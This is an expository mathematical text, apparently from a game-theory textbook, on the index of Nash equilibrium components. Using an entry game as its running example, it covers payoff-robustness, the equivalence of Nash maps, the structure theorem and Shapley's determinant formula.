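An open set of profiles with no equilibrium on its boundary is admissible, even if it contains several components of equilibria. Each component lies entirely inside or entirely outside such a set, because a connected set that lay partly in each would meet the boundary. The index over an admissible set is the sum of the indices of the components inside it. By additivity, any map close enough to BR has this same index over the set.

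In the entry game, for example, the whole square contains the segment, which has index 0, and the corner (L, l), which has index +1. These indices add up to +1, as the sum rule requires.

We cannot give an index to only part of a component. Suppose an open set contains the equilibrium (0, 1/3), in the middle of the Out segment, but not the whole segment. If we move along the segment from (0, 1/3) towards a point outside the set, the first point we reach that is not in the set lies on its boundary. That point is an equilibrium, so the set is not admissible. Every admissible neighbourhood of (0, 1/3) therefore contains the entire segment.

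If we ignored this and counted fixed points near (0, 1/3), the answer would depend on the map. In the original entry game, the map with c = 1/3 has one fixed point in the region where p is below 0.05 and q is between 0.2 and 0.5. That point is (0, 1/3), and its index is +1. The map with c = 0 has no fixed points in this region, since its fixed points in U have q = 0 and q ≈ 0.578. Making φ steeper and d smaller brings both maps as close to BR as we like, but the counts still differ. As c rises from 0 to 1/3, the fixed point on the edge enters the region through its lower side, at q = 0.2.

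## Why the index survives small changes in payoffs

The index of an admissible neighbourhood U is defined for a particular game. If the payoffs change while the players and their strategies stay the same, the equilibria in U may move, split, merge or disappear, but the index of U does not change until an equilibrium reaches the boundary of U. The proof also gives an explicit bound below which a change in payoffs never alters the index.

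### Best replies after a small change

A small change in payoffs can have a large effect on a best reply. In the entry game, suppose player 1's payoff from Out rises from 2 to 2.1. The payoff from L is 3q, so player 1 now switches from Out to L at q = 0.7 instead of q = 2/3. At q = 0.68, the best reply jumps from L to Out. But the graph of player 1's best replies hardly changes, because its vertical step only moves from 2/3 to 0.7.

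A small change in payoffs can also remove large parts of the graph of BR. When player 1 stays out, every q is a best reply for player 2, but after a tiny bonus for l the only best reply is q = 1. Every point of the new graph is still close to the old graph, but some points of the old graph are now far from the new one. This doesn't change the index, because the approximating map's graph only has to lie close to the graph of BR, not come near every part of it.

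Suppose no payoff changes by more than δ. Expected payoffs are averages of payoffs, so they don't change by more than δ either. Let τ be a μ-reply to σ in the new game, meaning that each player's payoff from τ against σ is less than μ below the best that player could get. In the old game, the best payoff is at most δ higher than in the new one, and the payoff from τ is at most δ lower. So τ is a (μ + 2δ)-reply to σ in the old game.

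### How large a change is safe

For each profile, take the largest amount that any one player could gain by switching to a best reply. This gain is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it varies continuously with the profile. Let D be its smallest value on the boundary of U. Since the boundary is closed and bounded and contains no equilibrium, D is positive.

Govindan and Wilson show that if every payoff changes by less than D/2, there is still no equilibrium on the boundary. At each boundary profile, some player originally has a pure strategy s that earns at least D more than the player's current strategy. The change can lower the payoff from s and raise the payoff from the current strategy by less than D/2 each, so s is still better.

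One way to complete the proof that the index is unchanged is to study the graph of the equilibria of all games with the given strategies. Using nearly best replies is more direct. Let δ be the largest change in any payoff, with δ < D/2, and let μ = D − 2δ. At every boundary profile, some player is at least μ short of the best payoff in the new game. Any continuous map that sends each profile to a μ-reply in the new game therefore gives the new game's index over U. But a μ-reply in the new game is a D-reply in the old one, so the same map also gives the old game's index over U, and the two indices are equal.

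In the entry game, let U again be the part of the square with p below 1/2 and q below 5/6. Out earns at least 1 more than R, so R stays strictly dominated as long as each payoff changes by less than 1/2, and we can keep working in the square. For this U, D is the limit on μ that we found earlier, which is 1/8 and occurs at p = 1/2, q = 3/4. The index of U therefore stays the same if each payoff changes by less than 1/16.

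The bound is conservative. At p = 1/2, q = 3/4, player 2 could gain only 1/8 by switching to l, because player 2 already plays l three quarters of the time. But l earns 1/2 more than r, and in an equilibrium no player uses a strategy that earns less than another, so a change in payoffs would have to close the whole gap of 1/2 to make this profile an equilibrium.

For U, the exact limit is δ = 1/4, where δ is the largest change allowed in any payoff. On the side p = 1/2, player 2 uses r although l earns 1/2 more. On the side q = 5/6, player 1 uses Out although L earns 1/2 more. Changing each payoff by at most δ can close a gap of at most 2δ, so no boundary profile becomes an equilibrium while δ is below 1/4. At δ = 1/4, lowering player 2's payoffs from l by 1/4 and raising those from r by 1/4 reduces the advantage of l to p − 1/2, which makes the boundary profile (1/2, 2/3) an equilibrium.

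### Larger changes

Let G and G′ be two games with the same players and strategies. For t between 0 and 1, let G_t be the game whose payoffs are (1 − t) times those of G plus t times those of G′. The best-reply correspondences of the games G_t form a homotopy from that of G to that of G′.

Suppose no game G_t on the path from G to G′ has an equilibrium on the boundary of U. Then each G_t has its own positive value of D, which we call D_t. Games on the path whose payoffs are within D_t/2 of those of G_t have the same index over U as G_t. The index over U is therefore constant near every t, and hence along the whole path, so G and G′ have the same index over U. The argument works for any continuous path of payoffs, not only a straight one.

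McLennan treats the index's invariance under small payoff changes as a consequence of continuity, the property that the index stays the same when a correspondence's graph changes slightly. Continuity is one of three axioms that characterise the index in *The Fixed Point Index*, a chapter of a textbook on fixed-point theory for economists. The other two are additivity and normalisation.

Govindan and colleagues state the homotopy property for a different path, which averages the two best-reply correspondences instead of the payoffs. For example, at q = 0.68, player 1's best reply is L when Out gives a payoff of 2, and Out when it gives 2.1. Averaging these replies gives an equal mixture of L and Out. Averaging the payoffs gives a game in which Out gives 2.05, and the best reply is Out. We can use either path to prove that two indices are equal. When we average the payoffs, every fixed point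 along the path is an equilibrium of some game, so we can check the boundary by solving games.

### A bonus for player 2

Suppose player 2 receives a bonus e for playing r, whatever player 1 does (a negative e is a penalty). This changes the advantage of l over r from p to p − e and leaves player 1's payoffs the same.

When e = 0.05, player 2 plays r if p is below 0.05, so player 1 stays out and (Out, r) is an equilibrium. If p is above 0.05, player 2 plays l, so player 1 plays L and (L, l) is an equilibrium. If p = 0.05, player 2 is indifferent. Player 1 mixes Out and L only if also indifferent between them, so q = 2/3.

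Two of these equilibria, (Out, r) and (0.05, 2/3), are in U. The first is strict, so its index is +1. Near the second, player 1's best reply jumps from Out to L as q rises, and player 2's jumps from r to l as p rises. If we replace these jumps with steep ramps of slopes a and b, the determinant is 1 − ab, which is negative, so the second equilibrium has index −1. The indices in U sum to 0.

When e = −0.05, the advantage of l is p + 0.05, which is always positive, so player 2 plays l and player 1 plays L. U contains no equilibria, so its index is again 0. Both values of e are within the safe limit of 1/16.

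| Bonus e | Equilibria in U | Index of U | Equilibria outside U |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | none | 0 | (L, l), index +1 |
| 0 | the Out segment, index 0 | 0 | (L, l), index +1 |
| 0.05 | (Out, r), index +1; (0.05, 2/3), index −1 | 0 | (L, l), index +1 |
| 0.5 | (Out, r), index +1 | undefined | (0.5, 2/3), on the boundary; (L, l), index +1 |
| 0.8 | (Out, r), index +1 | +1 | (0.8, 2/3), index −1; (L, l), index +1 |

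As e falls towards 0, the two equilibria in U approach (0, 0) and (0, 2/3), the ends of the Out segment. At e = 0 every profile on the segment is an equilibrium, and below 0 none of them is. The two equilibria disappear without merging, whereas two isolated fixed points of a map usually merge first.

As e rises, the equilibrium (e, 2/3) moves to the right. At e = 1/2 it reaches the boundary of U, so U is not admissible and has no index. For larger e, U contains only (Out, r) and has index +1. The equilibrium of index −1 still exists, but it is outside U. The larger set with p below 0.9 would have kept index 0 until e = 0.9.

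The total index over the whole square is always +1, because the square has no boundary relative to itself and so no equilibrium can leave it. At e = 1 the moving equilibrium reaches the right-hand edge. Player 2 is then indifferent when player 1 plays L, and the equilibria with p = 1 fill the segment from q = 2/3 to q = 1. This segment has index 0, because (Out, r) has index +1 and the total is +1. When e is above 1, the segment disappears and (Out, r) is the only equilibrium.

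### Components with a non-zero index

It follows that every component with nonzero index is payoff-robust. Let C be a component with index k ≠ 0, and let O be any open set that contains C. We choose an admissible neighbourhood U of C inside O and calculate D for U. Every game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by less than D/2 has index k over U. A game with no equilibrium in U would have index 0 over U, so each of these games has an equilibrium in U, and therefore in O.

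Govindan and Wilson extended this result, which they credit to Ritzberger, to games with duplicate strategies. Each profile of the larger game gives the same payoffs as some profile of the original game. If that original profile lies on the boundary of U, some player can gain at least D in both games. The limit D/2 therefore still applies after adding any number of duplicates. Adding duplicates also leaves the index of a component unchanged, so a component with a non-zero index is uniformly hyperstable.

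Every finite game has at least one component with nonzero index, because the indices of its components add up to +1. In the entry game, that component is (L, l). In a generic game, every equilibrium has index +1 or −1, so every equilibrium is payoff-robust.

The size of the index also gives a minimum number of equilibria in nearby generic games. *Polytope-form games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-form games* includes the result that all generic games close enough to a given one have the same signed count of equilibria near a component. This count is the component's index, and it is a sum of +1s and −1s. If a component has index 3, every such game therefore has an odd number of equilibria near it, and at least three.

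In the variant of the entry game where player 2 gets 1 from r and 0 from l after L, the Out segment has index +1. Because this index is non-zero, there is always an equilibrium near the segment after a small enough change in payoffs. If player 2 receives a bonus of 0.05 for playing l, the advantage of l is 0.05 − p. Player 2 then plays l when p is below 0.05, which makes player 1 enter, and r when p is above 0.05, which makes player 1 stay out. The only equilibrium is (0.05, 2/3), which is near one end of the segment. If r receives the bonus instead, the only equilibrium is (Out, r), at the other end.

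### Finding a zero index by destroying an equilibrium

The result also implies that a component that is not payoff-robust has index 0. In the original entry game, any penalty on r, however small, removes every equilibrium near the Out segment, so the segment has index 0. This argument needs no approximating map or determinant. It cannot show that an index is nonzero, because some components with index 0 are payoff-robust.

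Pahl discusses a three-player game, due to Eilon Solan and O. N. Solan, in which the index is hard to find by standard methods. Each player chooses a or b, and the payoffs range from −5 to 3. There is an equilibrium in which everyone plays a with probability 1/2. If players 1, 2 and 3 play a with probabilities 1/2 + z, 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, the advantage of a over b is

- 4(x − y + xy) for player 1,
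- 4(y − z + yz) for player 2,
- 4(z − x + zx) for player 3.

The equilibrium is isolated, but the determinant is zero there, so the sign rule doesn't apply. We can perturb the payoffs instead. Once we have chosen a neighbourhood, the D/2 bound gives a safe size of change, but that size can be very small. Let U be the cube where x, y and z are between −0.1 and 0.1. At its corner x = y = z = 0.1, each player's advantage from a is 0.04 and each plays a with probability 0.6, so no player can gain more than 0.016 by deviating. D is therefore at most 0.016, and the bound doesn't cover changes of 0.008 or more.

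We can avoid this calculation by finding an arbitrarily small change that leaves no equilibrium nearby. Give every player a bonus 4c for playing a, where c is positive. Near the old equilibrium all players mix, so in an equilibrium there each player must be indifferent. For player 1, this means x − y + xy + c = 0, which we can rearrange as

(y − x)(1 − x) = x² + c

The right-hand side is positive, and so is 1 − x, because x is at most 1/2. So y is greater than x. The same calculation for players 2 and 3 shows that z is greater than y and x is greater than z, which is impossible. However small c is, there is no equilibrium near the old one, so the old one has index 0.

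If b receives the bonus instead, the right-hand side becomes x² − c. When c is small, the game has two equilibria near the old one, at x = y = z = √c and x = y = z = −√c. By invariance, their indices must add up to 0.

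## Why different definitions give the same number

Many papers take the index of an explicit continuous map whose fixed points are the equilibria, instead of approximating BR. Two such maps can send the same profile to very different profiles, but they give the same index if each comes from a formula that applies to every game and varies continuously with the payoffs.

### Two maps with the same fixed points

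Nash used a map of this kind in 1951 to prove that equilibria exist. For each pure strategy s, let φ_s be the amount by which switching to s would raise the player's current payoff, or 0 if it would not. Nash adds φ_s to the probability of s, then divides all the player's probabilities by 1 plus the sum of the φ's so that they add up to 1. If some φ_s is positive, at least one strategy in use earns no more than the current payoff, so its probability falls. The map therefore fixes a profile only if no player can improve, so every fixed point is an equilibrium.

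Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map adds each strategy's payoff u_s to its probability σ_s, then takes the nearest point of the simplex. To find that point, we subtract one number v from every sum and replace negative results with 0, choosing v so that the total is 1. At a fixed point, a strategy in use satisfies σ_s = σ_s + u_s − v, so it earns v. An unused strategy earns at most v, so the fixed points are the Nash equilibria.

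In the entry game without R, at the profile p = q = 1/2, player 1 earns 1.5 from L and 2 from Out, and player 2 earns 1.5 from l and 1 from r. Nash's map sends this profile to (0.4, 0.6), and Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map sends it to (0.25, 0.75). The best reply to it is (0, 1).

### Multiplying the payoffs by a large number

To prove that Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map gives the same index as BR, Govindan and Wilson multiply every payoff by a positive number λ. This doesn't change which strategies are best, so the equilibria stay the same, but the map now adds λu_s to the probability of s.

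Suppose a strategy s earns at least 2/λ less than the best strategy. When we add the payoffs, scaled by λ, to the probabilities, the sum for s is at least 1 below the sum for the best strategy, because the scaled payoffs differ by at least 2 and the probabilities can offset at most 1 of that. The projection gives the best strategy a probability of at most 1, so it gives s a probability of 0. The map therefore uses only strategies that earn less than 2/λ below the best payoff, so its values are μ-replies with μ = 2/λ.

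For large enough λ, the map's graph lies inside any given neighbourhood of the graph of BR. In the entry game at p = 0 and q = 0.7, for example, L is better than Out by 0.1, and the map gives L a probability of 0.05 when λ = 1, 0.5 when λ = 10, and 1 when λ = 20.

Let U be an admissible neighbourhood, and let D again be the minimum, over the boundary of U, of the largest gain available to any one player. If λ is at least 2/D, the map with multiplier λ is close enough to BR to give the index of U. As the multiplier falls continuously from λ to 1, the fixed points remain the equilibria of the original game, so none is on the boundary of U. By the homotopy property, the original map gives the same index. For the set U we used in the entry game, D = 1/8, so λ = 16 is enough.

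This argument does not work for Nash's map, which gives weight to every strategy that improves on the current one, not just the best. Suppose a player's three strategies earn 0, 1 and 2, and the player currently uses the worst. As λ grows, the probabilities that Nash's map assigns to them approach 0, 1/3 and 2/3, while the best reply is to play the third strategy with certainty.

We can instead connect the two maps directly with a straight-line homotopy. Nash's map and Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map each replace a player's non-optimal strategy with one that earns strictly more against the same opponents. Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, so any weighted average of the two replacements also earns strictly more and differs from the current strategy. Every fixed point along the homotopy is therefore an equilibrium, and both maps give the same index.

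### Why a map for a single game is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that any continuous map with the right fixed points gives the right index, but this is false. For the entry game without R, let m = 1 − (p + q)/2, which is 0 at the corner (1, 1) and positive everywhere else in the square. Consider the map

p′ = p − m p

q′ = q − m max(0, q − 2/3)

This map fixes the corner and every point of the Out segment, and moves every other profile towards the segment. Its fixed points are therefore the equilibria of the entry game. It lowers p on the side of U where p = 1/2, and lowers q on the side where q = 5/6. So we can deform it in a straight line to the constant map with value (0, 1/3) without creating a fixed point on either side, and the segment has index +1 under this map. The total is +1, so the corner has index 0. The correct indices are 0 for the segment and +1 for the corner.

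Our map for the entry game gives the wrong index because no formula that varies continuously with payoffs can produce it. Suppose one did. A tiny bonus for l removes every equilibrium near the segment, so the formula's map for the game with the bonus would have no fixed point in U, and its index over U would be 0. But that map would be close to ours, and nearby maps have the same index, so its index would also have to be +1.

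For this reason Pahl (2022), in *Strategic-Form Games and an Index Theory for Extensive-Form Games*, defines a Nash map as a function of both the game and the profile, continuous in the two together, whose fixed points for each game are that game's equilibria. Wilson and Govindan had proved a uniqueness result for two-player games, where the index also agrees with Shapley's. Demichelis and Germano (2000), in *On the indices of zeros of Nash fields*, proved that for any number of players and strategies, the index of a component equals the degree of a projection from the graph of equilibria to the space of games. The definition of this degree doesn't involve a Nash map, so all Nash maps give the same index. The theorem also covers dynamics, which are rules for how players adjust their strategies over time, and essentially all dynamics give a component the same index.

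### The graph of equilibria

The graph of equilibria is the set of all pairs (game, profile) in which the profile is an equilibrium of the game. The projection maps each pair to its game, so the points of the graph above a game are its equilibria.

The degree of a component C counts how many times the part of the graph near C covers a nearby generic game, with each sheet of the graph counting +1 if the projection preserves orientation there and −1 if it reverses it. Comparing orientations requires coordinates on the graph, which Kohlberg and Mertens supplied in 1986 with their structure theorem. They proved that the graph is homeomorphic to the space of games, meaning that there is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between them with a continuous inverse. The graph may bend and fold over the space of games, but it has no holes, branches or separate pieces.

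Govindan and Wilson use a version of the theorem in which the payoffs change only through bonuses. Fix a game G and let g list one bonus for each pure strategy, which the player receives for using that strategy whatever the others do. Let G(σ) list the payoff of each pure strategy against σ. The correspondence sends a pair (g, σ), where σ is an equilibrium of the game with bonuses g, to

z = σ + G(σ) + g

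Every list z of numbers, one for each pure strategy, comes from exactly one pair. Let r be the map that takes each player's numbers to the nearest point of that player's simplex. Since σ is an equilibrium of the game with bonuses g, it is a fixed point of Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map for that game, which sends σ to r(σ + G(σ) + g) = r(z). So σ = r(z) and g = z − σ − G(σ). Conversely, for any z, if σ and g are defined by these two formulas, then σ is a fixed point of the map for the game with bonuses g, and therefore an equilibrium of that game.

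Pahl shows that counting over bonuses alone gives the same degree as counting over all payoffs. The proof uses the fact that any game's payoffs split uniquely into bonuses and a remainder, and that Kohlberg and Mertens's correspondence leaves the remainder unchanged.

### Why the index equals the degree

In the coordinates z, the projection from the graph to the bonuses is

z ↦ z − r(z) − G(r(z))

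This is the displacement of the map that first sends z to the nearest profile r(z) and then adds the payoffs to it. Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map does these two steps in the opposite order, so by commutativity the two maps have the same index around corresponding components. The index of the first map is the degree of its displacement around the points where the displacement is 0. Those are the points of the graph with no bonuses, which represent the equilibria of G. So the index of a component equals its degree.

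The formula also gives another proof that the indices add up to +1. The difference between z and g is σ + G(σ), which stays bounded however large z is. Shrinking this difference to 0 therefore deforms the projection into the identity without bringing any points in from infinity. So the projection has degree +1 over the whole space, and the signs of the sheets above a generic game sum to +1.

### The fold in the entry game

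The equilibria we found for each bonus e on r form a single curve in the three-dimensional space of points (e, p, q). The curve follows (L, l) as e increases to 1, then runs along a segment of equilibria at e = 1. It then follows the mixed equilibrium as e decreases to 0, runs along the Out segment at e = 0, and follows (Out, r) as e increases without bound.

The curve is S-shaped. An equilibrium has index +1 where the curve runs rightwards and −1 where it runs leftwards. Near the Out segment, the curve arrives from the right and leaves to the right, so it covers small positive values of e twice, with opposite signs, and does not cover small negative values. The signed count is 0 on either side, which is the index of the segment.

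We can check this with the formula by letting player 1's payoffs change as well. Suppose player 1 receives a bonus of 2a for L and player 2 receives a bonus of 2b for l, so that b = −e/2. The coordinates on the graph are x = p + (3q − 2)/2 + a and y = q + p/2 + b. The original game has a = b = 0, and its Out segment becomes the line segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 2/3) in the xy-plane. Three regions of the plane meet this segment.

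| Region | Equilibrium (p, q) | Bonuses (a, b) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0, y < 0 | (0, 0) | (x + 1, y) | +1 |
| x < 0, 0 < y < 1 | (0, y) | (x + 1 − 3y/2, 0) | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1, 0 < y < 1 | (x, y) | (1 − 3y/2, −x/2) | −3/4 |

The projection flattens the middle region onto the line b = 0, where player 2 has no bonus. It maps the other two regions to the side where b is negative, preserving orientation on one and reversing it on the other, so no point near the segment maps to positive b. For a = 0 and b = −0.025, which is a bonus of 0.05 for r, the two points above the game are (−1, −0.025) and (0.05, 2/3), which represent the equilibria (Out, r) and (0.05, 2/3) respectively.

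### Why all Nash maps agree

The structure theorem also leads to a direct proof that any two Nash maps give the same index, which Pahl adapts from an unpublished proof by Govindan and Wilson. Pahl encloses the set of profiles Σ in the interior of a slightly larger convex set Δ and extends both Nash maps to Δ by first retracting onto Σ. If a profile in Δ is not an equilibrium of a game, both maps have non-zero displacement there. It is then enough to deform one displacement into the other without creating a zero at any such pair of game and profile.

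No average of the two Nash maps has a fixed point on the boundary of Δ. Both maps send every boundary point into Σ, so every average does too, but the boundary points themselves lie outside Σ.

For the other profiles, we replace the bonuses g by the coordinates z and hold z fixed. Exactly one profile, r(z), is then an equilibrium, and it lies inside Δ. We can push any other profile in a straight line away from r(z) to the boundary of Δ, and it meets no equilibrium on the way. To deform one displacement into the other, we push the profile to the boundary, switch from the first Nash map to the second there, and bring the profile back. For a given game, the displacement on the boundary of U stays non-zero throughout this deformation, so the degree over U stays the same.

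### Adding duplicate strategies

Adding a copy of an existing strategy to a game also leaves the index of a component unchanged. Govindan and Wilson's 1997 proof of this was incomplete because it covered only copies of pure strategies. Their 2004 draft gives a short proof that also covers copies of mixed strategies.

Let G* be the game G with some duplicates added. The map π sends each profile of G* to the equivalent profile of G by replacing each duplicate with the strategy it copies. The map ι sends each profile of G to the same profile in G*, where nobody uses the duplicates. Let h be a continuous map whose values are μ-replies in G, with μ small enough for h to give the index of C. Define h* on the profiles of G* by applying π, then h, then ι.

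Equivalent profiles give every player the same payoffs, so the values of h* are μ-replies in G*. Therefore h* gives the index of the component of G* that consists of all profiles equivalent to those in C. Let k be the map "h, then ι", so that h* is "π, then k". Applying ι and then π changes nothing, so h is "k, then π". By commutativity, h and h* have the same index.

For example, suppose player 2 in the entry game has a third strategy that copies an equal mixture of l and r. After L, it pays 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. Player 2's mixed strategies now form a triangle, and the Out segment becomes a four-sided region, because player 1 stays out as long as the probability of l plus half that of the new strategy is at most 2/3. The profile (L, l) is still strict and has index +1, so the region has index 0, like the segment. If the third strategy copies l instead, (L, l) becomes a segment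 of equilibria in which player 2 mixes l with its copy, and that segment has index +1.

Pahl goes further and treats all equivalent mixed strategies of a player as a single point. The resulting strategy set need not be a simplex. In one of his examples, a player has four pure strategies, and an equal mixture of two of them is equivalent to an equal mixture of the other two, so the set is a square. The index is still the same, which was not obvious because there are fewer payoffs to perturb than in the original game. The proof for duplicates carries over, with π as the map that merges equivalent strategies.

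### Deleting inferior replies

If a strategy is not a best reply to any profile in a component C, we can delete it without changing the index of C. Govindan and colleagues use this fact for single regular equilibria, and the payoff-scaling argument extends it to components.

Since C is closed and bounded, s falls short by at least some c > 0 everywhere on C, and by at least c/2 on a small enough admissible neighbourhood U. Take Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti's map with payoffs multiplied by λ = 4/c. It gives zero probability to any strategy that falls short by 2/λ = c/2 or more, so it gives s zero probability on U. All its values there lie in the set of profiles without s, and by commutativity we can calculate the index inside that set. On that set the map equals the corresponding map for the game without s, because a strategy that receives zero probability does not affect the projection. C therefore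 has the same index in both games.

In the entry game, this rule covers R, which we have omitted so far. It does not cover L, which is worse than Out on most of the segment but equally good at the end where q = 2/3. If we delete L, player 1 always stays out, every q gives an equilibrium, and the only component has index +1. So a tie at a single point of the component is enough to make the deletion unsafe.

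Conversely, we can add strategies that are inferior replies to an equilibrium. The following table adds one strategy for each player, x and y, to the game after entry.

| | l | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **x** | 1, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Strategy x strictly dominates R, and y strictly dominates r. Once R and r are eliminated, L strictly dominates x and l strictly dominates y. So (L, l) is the only equilibrium, and its index is +1. Both x and y are inferior replies to (L, l), so (L, l) also has index +1 in the game without x and y.

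Adding inferior replies cannot make the mixed equilibrium of the game after entry unique, because its index stays at −1 and a unique equilibrium has index +1. Govindan and colleagues prove that adding finitely many inferior replies can make an isolated equilibrium unique if and only if its index is +1.

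## How the index is calculated

*Generic Robustness of Equilibria* (2024) points out that the index determines whether a component is topologically essential, so checking this requires information only about the game itself. Payoff-robustness, by contrast, concerns infinitely many nearby games. Calculating the index sometimes takes only a subtraction, but some mixed equilibria of three-player games require algebra.

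### Strict equilibria and subtraction

The easiest method uses two facts: a strict equilibrium has index +1, and the indices of all components add up to +1. If we know every component and the index of all but one, we can find the last index by subtraction. In the entry game, (L, l) is strict and the Out segment is the only other component, so the segment has index 1 − 1 = 0.

Von Schemde uses the same subtraction to build components with any negative index. Two players choose among n options and each earn 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. Player 2 also has an outside option, in which player 2 earns 9 and player 1 earns 0. The n profiles in which both players choose the same option remain strict equilibria, because 10 is more than 9. In the other equilibria of the matching game, players mix over two or more options and earn at most 5, so player 2 now prefers the outside option. The remaining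 equilibria form one component, in which player 2 takes the outside option and player 1 gives no option a probability above 0.9. Its index is 1 − n.

The method fails when more than one component has an unknown index. It also requires a complete list of the equilibria, which can be harder to obtain than the index.

### Shapley's determinant formula

For two players there is a formula that needs only the equilibrium in question. It applies to non-degenerate games, in which no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than it has pure strategies in use. In an equilibrium of such a game, both players use the same number k of pure strategies. Let A′ and B′ be the k × k tables of payoffs to players 1 and 2 from the strategies in use. If all payoffs are positive, the index is the sign of

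(−1)^(k+1) × det A′ × det B′

We can always make a player's payoffs positive by adding a large enough constant to all of them, which doesn't affect the equilibria. Shapley's 1974 paper uses the opposite sign, which later authors reversed so that strict equilibria have index +1. For a strict equilibrium, k = 1 and the formula is a product of positive numbers.

We can test the formula on the entry game with a bonus e = 0.05 for r. That game has a mixed equilibrium at p = 0.05, q = 2/3, which uses Out, L, l and r. After we add 1 to all of player 1's payoffs, the table is

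| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 3, 2 | 3, 2.05 |
| **L** | 4, 1 | 1, 0.05 |

Here det A′ = 3 × 1 − 3 × 4 = −9 and det B′ = 2 × 0.05 − 2.05 × 1 = −1.95. Their product is positive and (−1)³ is negative, so the index is −1, as we found earlier from steep ramps.

The condition that payoffs are positive matters. If we subtract 3 from player 1's original payoffs, Out pays −1 whatever player 2 does, and L pays 0 against l and −3 against r. The determinant is then +3, and the formula would wrongly give +1. The reason is easiest to see in a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d). If player 1's equilibrium payoff is v, then

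ad − bc = v (a + d − b − c)

Adding a constant to the payoffs changes v but not the second factor, so the determinant has the same sign as that factor only if v is positive. The second factor is the rate at which one strategy's advantage over the other changes with the opponent's probabilities, so Shapley's formula is equivalent to the sign rule for the Jacobian.

Shapley also proved that the paths of the Lemke–Howson algorithm join equilibria of opposite index, and von Stengel (2021) gives a simpler proof in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy is either unused or a best reply. The profiles that meet this condition for every pure strategy except possibly one chosen strategy form paths whose ends are equilibria.

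In the entry game with e = 0.05, suppose that l may be unsettled. A path then runs from (Out, r), at the bottom left corner of the square, up the left-hand edge to q = 2/3 and right to the mixed equilibrium at p = 0.05. Everywhere on this path, Out and r are best replies, and L is either unused or as good as Out. Suppose instead that r may be unsettled. A path then runs from the mixed equilibrium right along q = 2/3 to the edge p = 1, and up that edge to (L, l). So the first path joins the mixed equilibrium, which has index −1, to the strict equilibrium (Out, r), and the second joins it to the strict equilibrium (L, l).

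For each choice of strategy, one equilibrium is left unpaired, and its path leads to the algorithm's artificial starting point, where neither player has chosen a strategy. This point has index −1. A non-degenerate two-player game therefore has one more equilibrium of index +1 than of index −1.

With the determinant formula we can also build components of positive index. This is von Schemde's example, with player 2's outside option in the last column:

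| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 13, 13 | 7, 12 | 1, 14 | 0, 9 |
| **2** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 | 2, 1 | 0, 9 |
| **3** | 14, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 9 |

Without the outside option, the game has three equilibria. In the first, both players choose 2 and earn 8. In the second, both mix 1 and 2 equally and earn 10. In the third, both use the three strategies with probabilities 1/2, 1/12 and 5/12 and earn 7.5. For the equal mixture of 1 and 2, both determinants are 13 × 8 − 7 × 12 = 20 and k = 2, so its index is −1. Only this equilibrium gives player 2 more than 9, so only it survives when we add the outside option. The component in which player 2 takes the outside option must then have index +2. If we place n copies of the 3 × 3 game along a diagonal, with zeros elsewhere, n equilibria of index −1 remain and the component has index n + 1. The entry game has a component of index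 0, so every integer is the index of some component of a two-player game.

The formula doesn't apply to these components directly, because games with such components are degenerate. In the original entry game, for example, the pure strategy Out has two best replies, l and r. Applying the formula to the equilibrium (Out, r) with k = 1 would give +1, but (Out, r) belongs to the Out segment, whose index is 0.

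### Changing the payoffs and adding signs

When no formula applies to a component, the general method is to change the payoffs slightly and add the signs of the equilibria that appear near the component. Govindan and Wilson note that this works for any generic game sufficiently close to the original, and that each sign is that of a Jacobian determinant. For the Out segment, the bonus of 0.05 for r gave signs of +1 and −1, so the index is 0.

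It can be hard to tell whether a change in payoffs is "sufficiently" small. In the game with that bonus, the equilibrium (Out, r) is strict, so its index is +1. If we give l a bonus of 0.06, l is better than r for every p, player 1 enters, and no equilibrium remains near (Out, r). Someone who regarded 0.06 as a small change would wrongly conclude that the index was 0. The change is too large because player 2 loses only 0.05 by switching from r to l at (Out, r), which can't be inferred from the size of the payoffs, which run up to 3.

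Every component has a safe size, which is half the minimum of the largest gain from deviating over the boundary of an admissible neighbourhood. To calculate it, we first need a neighbourhood that we know contains no equilibrium outside the component. Then we have to minimise the largest gain over the whole boundary. With three or more players, the gains contain products of probabilities, so a search may stop at a local minimum that isn't the smallest value. We would then overestimate the safe size and couldn't rely on the result.

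We also have to find the equilibria of the new game. With two players this is a finite task, since we can go through all pairs of equally large sets of pure strategies and solve linear equations for each. For an n × n game, von Stengel compares this search, which covers about 4ⁿ pairs, with a search through the corners of certain polyhedra, which covers about 2.6ⁿ. With more players the equations are polynomial, and there may be any number of solutions close together. Missing one solution changes the computed index unless we also miss another of opposite index.

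### Smaller games

Before applying any of these methods, we can make the game smaller by deleting strategies that are not best replies anywhere on the component. In the matching game with three options and no outside option, a player who faces an equal mixture of the first two options earns 5 from either of them and 0 from the third. Deleting the third option leaves a 2 × 2 game in which both determinants are 100, so the index is −1, which agrees with the sum rule.

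When a game consists of separate games, the index of an equilibrium is the product of its indices in those games. Suppose that two pairs of players each play the game that follows entry, and that neither pair's choices affect the other's payoffs. Each equilibrium of the resulting four-player game combines one equilibrium from each pair. In four of these, both pairs play a strict equilibrium, and the index is +1. In another four, only one pair mixes, and the index is −1. In the last, both pairs mix, and the index is (−1) × (−1) = +1. The total is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, as it should be. If both pairs play the entry game instead, every component that involves an Out segment has index 0.

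### An algebraic method for mixed equilibria

Pahl developed a method for calculating the index of an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every pure strategy, without changing the payoffs. Near such an equilibrium, the only conditions for equilibrium are that each player is indifferent between all their pure strategies. These conditions are polynomial equations in the strategy probabilities, and Pahl proves that the index is the degree of this system at the equilibrium.

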